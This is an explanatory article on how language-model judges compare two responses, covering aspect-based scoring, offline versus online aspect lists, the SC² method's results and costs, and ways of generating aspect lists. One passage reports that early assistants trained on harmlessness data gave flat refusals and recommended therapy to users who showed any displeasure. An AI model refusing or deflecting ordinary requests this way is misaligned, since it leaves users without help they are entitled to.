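# Splitting preference judgments into named aspects, and when to generate the aspect list

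## What it means to split a preference judgment into aspects

A preference judgment is a decision about which of two responses to the same prompt, written by one or two language models, is better. Developers use these judgments to compare and train models because most open-ended requests have no answer key. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on this kind of training, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither is correct or incorrect, but a reader can still prefer one. At first people made these judgments, and now language models make many of them too. A model can give one overall verdict, or it can first assess the responses on named qualities, called aspects, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or accuracy. Papers also call aspects criteria, features, principles or rubric items.

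### Preference pairs, judges and reward models

Suppose a user asks how to open a padlock without its key. Response A explains in five steps how to release the catch with a strip of thin metal. Response B declines to explain and suggests calling a locksmith. The prompt and the two responses form a preference pair. Once somebody picks a response, it is labeled "chosen" and the other is labeled "rejected". As Lambert points out, "chosen" only means better than the alternative. Both responses may contain errors, and a model can still learn from the pair.

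A judge is a language model prompted or trained to make preference judgments or score responses. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the procedure as $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$, where $J$ is the judge, the $C$s are the candidate responses and $R$ is the result. Judging is pointwise with one candidate and pairwise with two. Two pointwise scores also yield a preference for the response with the higher score.

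A reward model is a model whose scores serve as the training signal for another model. The usual kind learns from labelled pairs. It assigns each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x, y)$, and the difference between two such numbers gives the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first response:

$$P(y_1 > y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training lowers $-\log P(\text{chosen} > \text{rejected})$ across the dataset, which pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. The formula has no terms for separate aspects, so all the reasons people preferred a response have to be combined into one number.

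Accuracy is the share of judgments that match the reference label, usually a human preference. Guessing between two responses gives 50%. The upper limit is harder to state because people disagree. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic researchers agreed with the paid crowdworkers who labelled the data only about 63% of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measures agreement as the probability that two randomly drawn judges agree on a randomly drawn question. On the test's opening questions, excluding ties, human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, and GPT-4, the strongest judge then, agreed with the experts 85% of the time. With ties included, these figures fell to 63% and 66%.

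Accuracy also depends on which pairs a test contains. Bai and colleagues trained reward models of the kind above, which they call preference models. One of them reached 74% accuracy on pairs from their earliest assistant and 67% on pairs from later, better ones, where the two responses were harder to tell apart. Comparing two ways of judging therefore requires testing both on the same pairs.

### The four steps

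A judge that splits its judgment has to obtain a list of aspects, assess the responses on each aspect, combine the results, and give a verdict. For the padlock question the list might hold helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy. Suppose the judge scores each response from 1 to 5:

| Aspect | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5 | 2 |
| Harmlessness | 2 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 4 | 4 |

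The third step, aggregation, turns these six numbers into one preference. A common form is a weighted sum, $S(y) = \sum_i w_i s_i(y)$, where $s_i$ is the score on aspect $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. With equal weights, both responses total 11. If helpfulness counts double, A wins by 16 to 13, and if harmlessness counts double, B wins by the same margin. The scores are the same in all three cases, so a judge can assess every aspect well and still reach a verdict that people reject. Li and colleagues also describe a different kind of aggregation, in which the model is given the results for each aspect and writes an overall judgment.

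The verdict is a separate step because the combined result does not always determine it. A narrow lead, for example, could count as a win or a tie. In pairwise scoring, the outcome can also depend on which response the judge reads first. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran their judge twice on each pair, swapping the order, and declared a winner only when the same response won both times.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness as two datasets

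Much of the vocabulary of aspects comes from data that Bai and colleagues collected, though they ran two separate tasks rather than asking workers to split each judgment. In the helpfulness task, a crowdworker asked an assistant for help or advice, saw two responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In the harmlessness task, which they also call red teaming, the worker tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. The worker then chose the more harmful response, so the other response counts as the better one. Over three rounds of collection, the researchers gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

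The workers received hardly any definition of "helpful" or "harmful". The aim was to test a training method, and the workers could interpret both words as they saw fit. Helpfulness is therefore a broad label in this dataset. It includes honesty, since the instructions stated that lying is not helpful, but the workers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with broken web links.

The two qualities conflict because the safest response to a doubtful request is often a refusal, which gives the user nothing, while the most obliging response may help someone do harm. Bai and colleagues measured the conflict by training preference models on one dataset and testing them on the other. Accuracy fell well below 50%, worse than guessing. Models trained on a mixture of both datasets could handle both, and large models did so more easily. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness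 tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness dropped by 7.4% in their smallest model and by 1.5% in their largest.

Some of the conflict came from how the data was collected. Workers in the harmlessness task kept choosing the worse response, so the conversations grew steadily worse and the data held few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. A flat refusal was enough to earn a high score. Some early assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers would have preferred a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. They advised others to have workers choose the better response instead.

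"Helpfulness" and "harmlessness" can thus refer to datasets or to aspects. In this data they are names of datasets, and each pair has one label from one task. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, describes how a worker sees a prompt and two responses and chooses the more helpful or more harmless one, depending on the task. Nobody recorded whether the more helpful response was also the more harmful. In a split judgment the words name aspects, and the judge assesses both on the same pair. Both uses can occur in one experiment. For example, a judge may score clarity, accuracy and tone on pairs from the harmlessness dataset, and its accuracy "on harmlessness" is then its accuracy on those pairs, whatever aspects it used.

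### Mentioning, assessing and training on aspects

The most limited way to use aspects in judging is to mention them in the prompt. The standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". The model then compares the responses in a short explanation and names A, B or a tie. It gives no separate result for any of the six qualities and doesn't show how much each one counted. Although the prompt lists aspects, this is a holistic judgment, meaning one overall verdict without separate verdicts on aspects. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of judging by explicit criteria, also classes the benchmark built around this prompt as holistic. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged the limitation and suggested that separating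 the dimensions would give a more comprehensive evaluation.

A holistic judge with this prompt already has six qualities to consider. If a split judge does better, the gain may come from the separate assessments, from a better list, or from the extra text the model writes before its verdict.

Explicit assessment goes further, because the judge has to return a result for each aspect. Two prompts in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) show the difference. In the first, the model reads that people on Reddit tend to upvote answers that are helpful, relevant or entertaining, but it predicts only which of two answers will get more upvotes. In the second, which covers only harmfulness, the model considers whether a response is offensive, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice carelessly, and replies yes or no. A judge that answered a question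 like the second for every aspect on its list would be splitting the judgment fully.

Developers can also train a model on aspect scores. Li and colleagues describe datasets of responses that people rated on several aspects, which researchers then used to tune judge models. The aspects shape such a model before it sees the pair it has to judge. A model trained on the data of Bai and colleagues instead learns from one choice per pair and never sees the same response scored on two aspects.

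### Where the list comes from

An offline list is made once for a whole task and reused for every pair. An online list is made anew for each prompt or pair while the judge is working. Yan and colleagues tried both kinds with a single judge. An offline list is easy to reuse, people can check it in advance, and every pair is judged by the same standard. But it also has to suit prompts that nobody anticipated. For example, "depth" is a reasonable aspect for judging an essay on monetary policy but a strange one for a reply to the padlock question.

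Online lists differ in how much the model has seen when it writes them. A model that has seen only the prompt might propose that a good answer on padlocks gives workable steps, names the tools and considers who may own the lock. The same list can then be used for any response to that prompt. A model that has also read responses A and B can ask about the point on which they differ, such as whether a refusal leaves a locked-out owner with anything useful to do. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish criteria grounded in the task from criteria grounded in the model's behaviour, and the second kind includes criteria designed to tell candidate responses apart. A list written after reading both responses is more likely to include the aspect that decides the comparison, but the model may already favour one response and name the qualities that support it.

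A revised list changes during training as the model's responses change. Criteria that separated good responses from bad ones at the start may stop being useful once nearly every response meets them. Some papers also call these lists "online", although a list can stay the same for thousands of pairs between revisions. Bai and colleagues use "online" for training that collected new human choices between responses from updated models about once a week, without an aspect list.

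### The case for splitting and the doubt about it

One argument for splitting is that it replaces a hard question with easier ones. To decide which padlock response is better, a judge must consider facts about locks, guesses about the user and a view about risk all at once. It is a much narrower question whether the five steps would open the lock. Chen and colleagues apply this reasoning fully in what they call atomic criteria, where the judge decides only whether a response meets a condition, not by how much.

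Splitting also makes a verdict easier to inspect. If B wins because of its harmlessness score, a developer can see that and dispute the score or change its weight. A holistic judge can also produce written explanations, which Zheng and colleagues count as an advantage of the method. But these are free text and may cover accuracy for one pair and level of detail for the next, which makes verdicts hard to compare across a dataset.

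A preference may not be a sum of parts. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Writing an aspect list means trying to formalize those intuitions, and the list may leave out whatever people cannot put into words. The parts may also interact. The same researchers observe that harmlessness often acts as a constraint on helpfulness. In a weighted sum, enough extra helpfulness can make up for a given amount of harm, but many people would reject a dangerous response however useful it was. Lambert makes a more general objection to reward models, which at best compress many dimensions of preference into one number, and cites researchers in human-computer interaction who argue that any numerical model of preference may miss something relevant to the situation. A set of aspect scores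 keeps more of those dimensions separate, but it is still a numerical model, and the scores have to be combined into a single preference before the judge can give a verdict.

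## One judge tested with offline and online aspect lists

Comparing offline and online lists across different judges is difficult because the judges usually also differ in their models, prompts and test pairs. In *On What Basis?* (2023), Yan, Liu and colleagues ran a single judge, SC² (short for structured comparative reasoning), with both kinds of list. They presented the work at the 2024 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics as *Predicting Text Preference Via Structured Comparative Reasoning*. SC² used PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, to compare the two responses in writing, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to give the verdict. Newer models have replaced all three, so the accuracy figures below are out of date, but working out what caused them poses the same problem for newer judges.

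### A table in place of free reasoning

Yan and colleagues started from a fault in the explanations that models write before giving a verdict. In their example, a user asks a chatbot whether two American benefit programmes, SSDI and SSI, cover only physical disabilities or mental ones too. Both responses say that people with mental disabilities can qualify. A model that reasons step by step first notes that both responses are accurate on this point, but then prefers the second for stating that the programmes cover mental disabilities. Its verdict disagrees with the label.

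SC² has the model sort its observations before any verdict. It first proposes a set of aspects $a = \{a_1, \dots, a_n\}$, each a short phrase. For each aspect $a_i$ it then writes a comparison $c_i$ with three entries: properties that only the first response has ($c_i^{\leftarrow}$), properties that only the second has ($c_i^{\rightarrow}$), and properties that both share ($c_i^{\cap}$). The comparisons together form a table. For the padlock question in the previous section, two rows might look like this (an invented illustration):

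| Aspect | Only in A | Only in B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Five steps the user can follow at once | Names a professional who can do the job | Points to a way of getting the lock open |
| Harmlessness | Method would also open someone else's lock | Gives no method | No question about who owns the lock |

A row is consistent if nothing in its last column is also listed as a difference. If "points to a way of getting the lock open" were also listed under B, the row would repeat the mistake from the benefits example.

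The probability of a table, given the aspects, is

$$P(c \mid a) \propto \prod_i l(c_i) \, P(c_i \mid c_{<i}, a)$$

Here $P(c_i \mid c_{<i}, a)$ is the probability that the language model generates row $i$ given the earlier rows, and $l(c_i)$ is a positive number that increases with the row's consistency. A table scores high if the model is likely to generate it and its shared and distinct entries don't overlap.

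In the last step, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 receives the user's request, both responses and the chosen table, explains its preference and picks one response. With $a^*$ and $c^*$ for the chosen aspects and table, the verdict is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid a^*, c^*)$$

SC² uses no scores or weights, whereas DnA-Eval, another judge that works aspect by aspect, computes its verdict from weighted scores. The final SC² prompt states only that the model "can use" the table, so the model doesn't have to rely on it. A developer can read the table the model was given, but cannot tell from it which row determined the verdict.

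### Choosing one table out of eight

The formula assumes that somebody can compute $l$, and language models are unreliable when asked for a numerical consistency score. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced the score with a comparison between two tables $c$ and $c'$:

$$l'(c, c') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l(c) \geq l(c') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This comparator is a prompt to choose the more consistent of two tables for the same pair of responses, with worked examples written by experts. Their instructions restricted the question to one fault, listing something as both shared and different in the same row.

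PaLM 2-L writes eight candidate tables, which make up the set $C$. The best candidate is the one that wins the most contests against the others:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} \sum_{c' \in C \setminus \{c\}} l'(c, c')$$

Running the comparator for each of the eight tables against the other seven takes 56 model calls. To save calls, SC² uses a knockout tournament. It pairs the tables at random, pairs the four winners again, and then compares the last two, for a total of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons.

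The tournament finds the same winner as the full search only if the comparator is transitive, meaning that if table A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. This isn't guaranteed with a language model. If three tables beat each other in a circle, the winner depends on the order in which they are compared. In *War of Thoughts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues describe the same weakness in tournament methods for reasoning problems, where it makes the ordering of candidates unstable. For SC², the loss in accuracy seems to have been small. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy was 63% with a table picked at random from the eight, 71% with the tournament and 73% with the full search. The full search needed eight times as many calls as the tournament and about five times as much input text. If this experiment used 100 pairs, as a related one on the same set did, the full search judged two more pairs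 correctly than the tournament.

The comparator checks whether a table is consistent with itself but never checks it against the responses, so a table that credits response A with an invented feature can still win every comparison. Yan and colleagues tried to measure accuracy separately, using two models that scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the two responses a table covered and whether the responses supported its contents. The scores hardly differed between versions of SC². The researchers suspected that the tables contained invented names and places that such measures miss. But the scores would also hardly differ if choosing the most consistent table did not produce a more truthful one.

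### Two ways to obtain the aspects

SC² can take its aspects from either of two sources, and the later steps stay the same.

For the online list, the model reads the request and both responses in each pair, reasons step by step and proposes aspects. It does this several times, and SC² keeps the aspects the attempts agree on most. This applies self-consistency, a general technique that takes a model's most common answer across repeated attempts at the same question.

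For the offline list, Yan and colleagues extracted aspects from 50 pairs for each task and consolidated them into five. An aspect that matters for only one or two of the 50 pairs is unlikely to be among the five.

### Accuracy on five sets of pairs

The tests used five sets of pairs covering three kinds of task. Two sets came from OpenAI's data on summaries, one of Reddit posts and one of news articles. Two came from the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues. The fifth came from a news search collection, and the judge had to pick which of two articles was more relevant to a query. Each set held between 249 and 291 pairs, 1,305 in all, after the researchers dropped pairs where they couldn't parse the GPT models' output.

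Yan and colleagues compared SC² with simpler prompts. Direct prompting asks for a short explanation and a choice. A second version adds the aspect list and tells the model to consider it, but doesn't ask for a result on each aspect. The step-by-step prompt adds an instruction to think the question through first. Self-consistency runs the step-by-step prompt eight times and takes the majority answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. For methods that use aspects, they reported whichever list did better.

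| Verdict model and method | Reddit summaries | News summaries | Helpful | Harmless | News retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct | 62.89 | 61.39 | 58.40 | 58.15 | 44.36 |
| GPT-3.5, direct with aspects | 62.50 | 62.55 | 59.20 | 53.72 | 46.18 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 63.67 | 64.48 | 59.00 | 56.94 | 47.64 |
| GPT-3.5, self-consistency | 65.23 | 63.32 | 60.60 | 58.75 | 50.55 |
| GPT-3.5, SC² | 68.36 | 68.34 | 63.20 | 59.76 | 53.09 |
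| GPT-4, direct | 66.41 | 64.86 | 62.60 | 58.85 | 52.00 |
| GPT-4, direct with aspects | 65.63 | 65.25 | 60.60 | 60.97 | 55.64 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 68.75 | 68.34 | 63.00 | 60.56 | 59.64 |
| GPT-4, self-consistency | 71.67 | 68.12 | 64.00 | 60.76 | 61.82 |
| GPT-4, SC² | 73.83 | 71.43 | 66.60 | 62.98 | 64.73 |

SC² has the highest figure in every column for both models. Its average lead is 6.2 points over direct prompting and 2.8 points over self-consistency. The lead over direct prompting grows with input length. It averages 2.9 points on the harmless set (about 93 words per input), 4.4 on the helpful set (about 102 words), between 6 and 7 on the two summary sets, and 10.7 on news retrieval (about 947 words). This fits the idea that a table helps most when there is a lot to keep track of, but the five sets also differ in task, so length may explain little of the pattern.

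Using a better model helped about as much as using the full SC² procedure. GPT-4 with the plain step-by-step prompt averaged 64.1% over the five sets, and GPT-3.5 with SC² averaged 62.6%.

The harmless column needs separate caution because the paper's appendix prints one group of prompts for both chatbot sets, and these prompts ask which response is more helpful. If the judge was also asked this about the harmless pairs, it was answering a different question from the one the crowdworkers answered. As the previous section described, preference models trained on helpfulness alone did worse than guessing on harmlessness. Such a mismatch would lower accuracy for every method in the column, and no aspect list could fully correct for it.

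### Offline against online

With SC², the offline list scored higher than the online list in nine of the ten combinations of verdict model and test set, and the two tied in the tenth. The average difference was about half a point.

The ten results include nine wins and no losses, but they aren't independent, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the same pairs with the help of tables from the same PaLM 2-L. If the results were independent coin flips, a record this lopsided in either direction would turn up about once in 256 tries. If each test set counts once, the record is five out of five, and coin flips would produce a record that lopsided once in 16 tries.

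The difference is also tiny in absolute terms. Half a point on 250 pairs is a little more than one pair. The standard error of a single accuracy figure, meaning the typical error that comes from testing on one random sample of pairs and not another, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{250}} \approx 0.03$$

or 3 points at an accuracy of 65%. Averaging five runs evens out the randomness in the model's output, but the sample of pairs stays the same.

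Because the judge used both lists on the same pairs, the uncertainty about their difference is smaller than this. It depends on how often the two versions of the judge disagreed about which response was better. If they disagreed on one pair in ten, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points on one set and 0.9 points over all 1,305 pairs, still more than the half point observed. The results would then be hard to reconcile with an advantage of 2 points or more for the online list. The experiment is stronger evidence that fitting the list to each pair has no large benefit than that a fixed list is better.

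Even a larger difference would not show that timing was the cause, because the two lists also differ in their source data and refinement. The offline list draws on 50 pairs and is consolidated to remove duplicates and rare aspects. The online list draws on one pair and is filtered only by agreement among several attempts by the same model. If the offline list did better because it was more carefully refined, an online list with equal refinement could do as well.

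Newer results suggest that refining the list can matter a good deal. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measured how often 19 language model judges agreed with each other, both on overall preferences and on 87 separate attributes of the responses. When each judge read an item once, agreement was 76.7% on overall preferences, 76.5% on all 87 attributes, and 81.0% on a core set of 20 attributes. The researchers had picked these 20 for how consistently each judge applied them and how many items they covered, without looking at agreement between judges. Keeping only the dependable attributes raised agreement by 4.5 points. Because this is agreement among models and not accuracy against human labels, the gain is not directly comparable to the half-point gain of a consolidated list over an unconsolidated one. It does give a reason to suspect that selection caused that half-point gain.

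One way to isolate the effect of tailoring would be to judge each pair with an online list made for a different pair from the same task. This list and the pair's own would come from the same procedure with the same amount of refinement, so only the match between list and pair would change. If accuracy stayed the same, the tailoring would have contributed nothing. A second test would vary the number of pairs used to make the offline list, from one to 50, to measure how much the extra pairs help.

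The choice of tasks also favours the offline list. What makes a summary good varies little from one Reddit post to another, so five aspects such as coverage and brevity could plausibly suit nearly every summary. The helpful set is more varied, since users can ask a chatbot for anything, but only about a fifth of the pairs came from it.

### Naming aspects and using them

Comparing direct prompting with and without the aspect list tests whether aspects help when the model only reads them. Over the ten combinations, adding the list raised accuracy by about 0.2 points on average. GPT-3.5 lost 0.2 points and GPT-4 gained 0.7. The instruction to think step by step, which contains no aspects, raised accuracy by 2.2 points over direct prompting.

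The list caused the largest fall on the harmless set, where GPT-3.5 dropped from 58.15% to 53.72%, or about 11 pairs out of 249. A list of qualities expected in a helpful answer could well draw a weak model towards the more obliging and more dangerous response. But GPT-4 rose from 58.85% to 60.97% on the same set, and with ten comparisons on small samples, one can easily drop by 4 points through chance.

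SC² beats direct prompting with aspects by 6.0 points on average, so a judge gains much more from a full table than from a list in its prompt, but only when the method has several candidate tables to compare. Yan and colleagues varied the number of candidates on two of the sets, with 100 pairs from each. With one candidate, the comparator has nothing to compare and is not used. The model still had its aspects and a written comparison under each, but accuracy fell to about the level of the simpler prompts. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates and levelled off beyond eight.

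This result also makes it less likely that SC²'s gain comes from the help of a second model. SC² gives the GPT models text from PaLM 2-L that the plain prompts lack, but the version with one table includes the same help and gains little or nothing.

SC²'s advantage could come entirely from selecting among comparisons rather than from using aspects, but the experiment doesn't test this. A test would have a judge write eight free-form comparisons without aspects and base its verdict on the one that contradicts itself least. The closest method in the experiment is self-consistency, which also produces eight explanations without aspects, but it takes a vote on the verdicts and never checks the explanations for contradictions. Its results therefore can't separate the effect of aspects from the effect of rejecting bad comparisons.

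The *JudgeProfile* measurements fit the view that aspect-level results need some filtering before they are dependable. With a single read, pairs of judges agreed on attributes about as well as on overall preferences, and attribute agreement was higher in only 95 of the 171 pairs. A stricter protocol counted an attribute only where both judges had reached a settled direction. Attribute agreement was then between 89% and 91%, depending on the averaging method, and exceeded preference agreement in all 171 pairs. Part of that rise occurs because the protocol leaves out attributes on which a judge could not settle. Selection also affects the study's human figures. Seven raters agreed 92.3% of the time on attributes and 62.1% on preferences, but on 23 selected cases with two or three selected attributes each.

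### Accuracy at equal numbers of calls

The results above compare methods that use different numbers of model calls, and more calls alone often improve results. With a list already in place, SC² needs 16 calls: eight to write the tables, seven to compare them and one for the verdict. Self-consistency with eight samples needs only eight calls, which puts it at a disadvantage, and the single-call prompts are at an even greater one.

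When Yan and colleagues gave the two methods equal numbers of calls, which method was more accurate depended on that number. At eight calls, self-consistency was more accurate than SC². By the count above, eight calls allow SC² only four candidate tables, because it uses four calls to write them, three to compare them and one to give the verdict. That is half the number of tables at which its accuracy levelled off. SC² uses many of its calls before it produces any verdict, whereas every call in self-consistency adds a vote.

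The number of calls is also a rough measure of cost, because providers charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. Calls in SC² tend to be longer than calls in self-consistency, since the comparator reads two whole tables each time and the final call includes a table as well as both responses. Comparing the methods at equal amounts of text would probably be less favorable to SC² than comparing them at equal numbers of calls.

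### People who read the tables

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the tables help people judge. Annotators from an internal pool read a request with two texts and chose the better text or declared a tie. They then saw a table and could change their answer. Some tables came from the full version of SC² and others from the version with a single candidate and no comparator. Three annotators answered each question, and all three gave usable answers for 96 pairs of the helpful set and 98 of the Reddit set. A correct choice earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a wrong choice −1.

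After reading tables from the full version, annotators tended to switch to the response labelled as better. Tables from the single-candidate version could mislead them and keep them from the right choice. Both kinds of table came with the same invitation to reconsider, so the invitation alone doesn't explain the difference. Several annotators wrote that the table compared the answers concisely or made their implications clearer. Others complained of invented statements, more often when the table hadn't gone through the comparator.

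The study shows that people take such tables seriously, even bad ones. This weakens one argument for splitting, that a person can inspect the separate results and catch mistakes. An annotator who trusts a table may check the two texts less carefully, and the comparator doesn't catch a false statement that fits its row. The study also used only the helpful and Reddit sets, with texts the researchers had screened for harmful or violent content, so it doesn't cover requests where the safer response and the more useful one differ.

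### What the two lists cost

An offline list has a setup cost that doesn't depend on how many pairs the judge later sees. An online list has no setup cost but adds calls to every pair. If the setup takes $S$ calls and the online list takes $k$ calls per pair, the costs are equal after

$$N = \frac{S}{k}$$

pairs.

As an illustration, suppose that the setup takes two calls for each of the 50 pairs and one more to consolidate the results, which makes 101. Suppose also that an online list takes eight calls, because the model proposes aspects eight times before SC² keeps the most widely shared ones. Both numbers are assumptions for the sake of the example. The lists then break even at 101 / 8 ≈ 12.6, or about 13 pairs:

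| Pairs judged | Calls for an offline list | Calls for online lists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 80 |
| 13 | 101 | 104 |
| 250 | 101 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 80,000 |

The rest of the judge makes the same number of calls with either list, which narrows the relative difference between them. SC² makes another 16 calls per pair, so judging 250 pairs takes 4,101 calls with an offline list and 6,000 with online lists, or 46% more. A judge that needs only one further call per pair takes 351 calls with an offline list and 2,250 with online lists, more than six times as many.

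The result depends on how the online list is made. If the model proposes its aspects in one attempt, it needs one call per pair, which moves the break-even point to 101 pairs. That list would not even be filtered by agreement between attempts, and Yan and colleagues did not report how accurate it would be.

The calculation also assumes that all the pairs belong to one task. A developer who compares two summarization models on thousands of articles passes 13 pairs almost at once, and a half-point difference in accuracy in either direction would hardly justify the extra calls for online lists. A general chatbot receives requests for poems, legal summaries and computer code, and each kind of request may need its own list, which takes another 101 calls. Kinds that come up fewer than 13 times take fewer calls to judge online. To use offline lists, the developer also has to identify the kind of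 each new request, which may take another call for every pair.

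## How an aspect list is made in advance

An offline list can come from people, a model given only the task, a collection of responses, or a judge's past mistakes. People and such a model can write a list before anyone has gathered responses. The other two methods need data, and learning from mistakes also needs human labels to show where the judge went wrong.

### People write the list

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, tested a list of two aspects at Microsoft. Their judge, a version of GPT-4, read a search query and a document and decided how relevant the document was. With some prompts, it first scored the document from 0 to 2 on topicality (how well the content matches what the searcher probably wanted) and on trustworthiness, then gave an overall score, which didn't have to be the average of the two.

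The researchers compared the results with the labels of trained assessors on 3,000 pairs of query and document. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of documents on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If they agree on 80% of documents and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

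Thomas and colleagues switched five parts of the prompt on and off, which gave 32 prompts. Asking for aspect scores raised kappa by 0.21 on average, more than any other part. When they added only the aspects to the plainest prompt, kappa rose from 0.38 to 0.60. The probability that the model ranked two documents in the same order as the assessors rose from 73% to 82%. That probability is the measure closest to accuracy on preference pairs.

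Thomas and colleagues think the improvement more likely came from labelling in steps, whatever the steps were, than from topicality and trustworthiness being the right aspects. They instructed the model to output scores without any reasoning, so the aspect scores let it write something before the overall score. Testing a prompt with two irrelevant scores would help separate the two explanations. The prompt's wording mattered about as much as the aspects. Across 42 paraphrases of the best prompt, all with the same two aspects, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72.

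Newer models can still benefit from hand-written criteria. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested GPT-5.4 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the judge scores four responses and must rank the best one first. Before collecting any data, they wrote one sentence of criteria for each of the benchmark's five categories. For maths, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.7%, with most of the gain in maths (12 points) and safety (3.3 points).

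The judge read the added sentence but did not score it separately, so this experiment tests mentioning aspects, not splitting the judgment. The benchmark counts a tie for first place as an error, and the share of ties fell by 3 points, as much as accuracy rose, so the sentence may have helped mainly by reducing ties. Lail and Markham also got each prompt's category from the benchmark, whereas a judge in everyday use would have to work it out.

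### A model proposes the list

A model can also write a list from a description of the task. In *CoAScore*, Gong and Mao (2023) told ChatGPT what kind of text it would evaluate and which quality it would finally rate, such as the overall quality of a chat reply. They asked for 5, 10 or 20 related aspects, each with a short description. For chat replies, the model proposed relevance, coherence, completeness, accuracy and naturalness, among others. It wrote the list before seeing any conversation, so the same list could be used for all of them. In a second call, the model scored a reply on every aspect, and in a third, it used those scores to rate the target quality.

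Gong and Mao compared the generated aspects with those in TopicalChat, a dataset of 300 chat replies that people had rated on five qualities. To rate each quality, the judge used either the dataset's other qualities or its own list as supporting aspects. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the judge puts the replies in the same order as people do, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

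| Quality to rate | No supporting aspects | Dataset's aspects | 5 generated | 20 generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.514 | 0.494 | 0.587 | 0.596 |
| Understandable | 0.410 | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.542 |
| Interesting | 0.549 | 0.566 | 0.546 | 0.595 |
| Maintains context | 0.501 | 0.399 | 0.544 | 0.553 |
| Overall | 0.592 | 0.628 | 0.625 | 0.641 |

On average, the dataset's aspects hardly improved on using none (0.517 against 0.513), while five generated aspects reached 0.567. But the model generated its aspects to support one particular rating, while the dataset's creators chose theirs as separate things to measure. The difference may therefore reflect how well the aspects fit the rating more than whether people or models write better lists. With only 300 replies, differences of a few hundredths could also be due to chance.

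An aspect list can be too long. On SummEval, a dataset of rated news summaries, the average correlation rose from 0.361 without supporting aspects to 0.431 with ten, then fell to 0.387 with twenty. The aspects' scores mattered more than their names. When Gong and Mao gave the model the aspects without their scores, it did worse on TopicalChat than with no aspects.

A model can propose any number of aspects, so someone has to decide which to keep. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, studied this problem in legal due diligence, where reviewers check a company's documents before a deal. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to write one list per assignment from the instructions and documents. The full pool of proposals covered 87.6% of the criteria that experts had written for the same assignments. When they cut the pool to 60 criteria with an automatic ranking that did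 not use the experts' lists, coverage fell to 34.9%. A different choice of 60 from the same pool would have kept all 87.6%.

The ranking favoured proposals that resembled many others in the pool, so it could fill the list with versions of one requirement and drop a rare but important one. The test covered only four assignments, and the same model wrote the criteria and judged which ones matched the experts'. Still, the model's proposals included most of the experts' criteria, and the ranking removed more than half of those.

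### Discovering aspects in data

Another way to find aspects is to look at what distinguishes actual responses. SC² did this on a small scale, drawing five aspects from 50 pairs. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) automated this search so it could handle larger collections.

Their method has GPT-4o compare each text with five others from the collection and propose five features that set it apart. A feature is a statement that is either true or false of a text. The method groups similar features, keeps one from each group, and drops any that apply to fewer than 5% of the texts. It then builds the final list one feature at a time, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. If $\Phi$ is the list so far and $\Phi(x)$ the features in it that are true of text $x$, the next feature is

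$$F^* = \arg\min_F \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{PPL}\left(x^{(n)} \mid (\Phi \cup \{F\})(x^{(n)})\right)$$

The method repeatedly adds the feature that most helps a model predict the $N$ texts from their descriptions. It stops when the list is long enough or no further feature helps.

To test the features on preferences, the researchers ran the method on 1,000 preferred responses from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, and on another 1,000 from SHP, a collection of Reddit answers. GPT-4 then rated responses on each feature, and the researchers trained a simple model on labelled pairs to combine the ratings. For comparison, they used the hand-written features of compositional preference models, 14 by their count.

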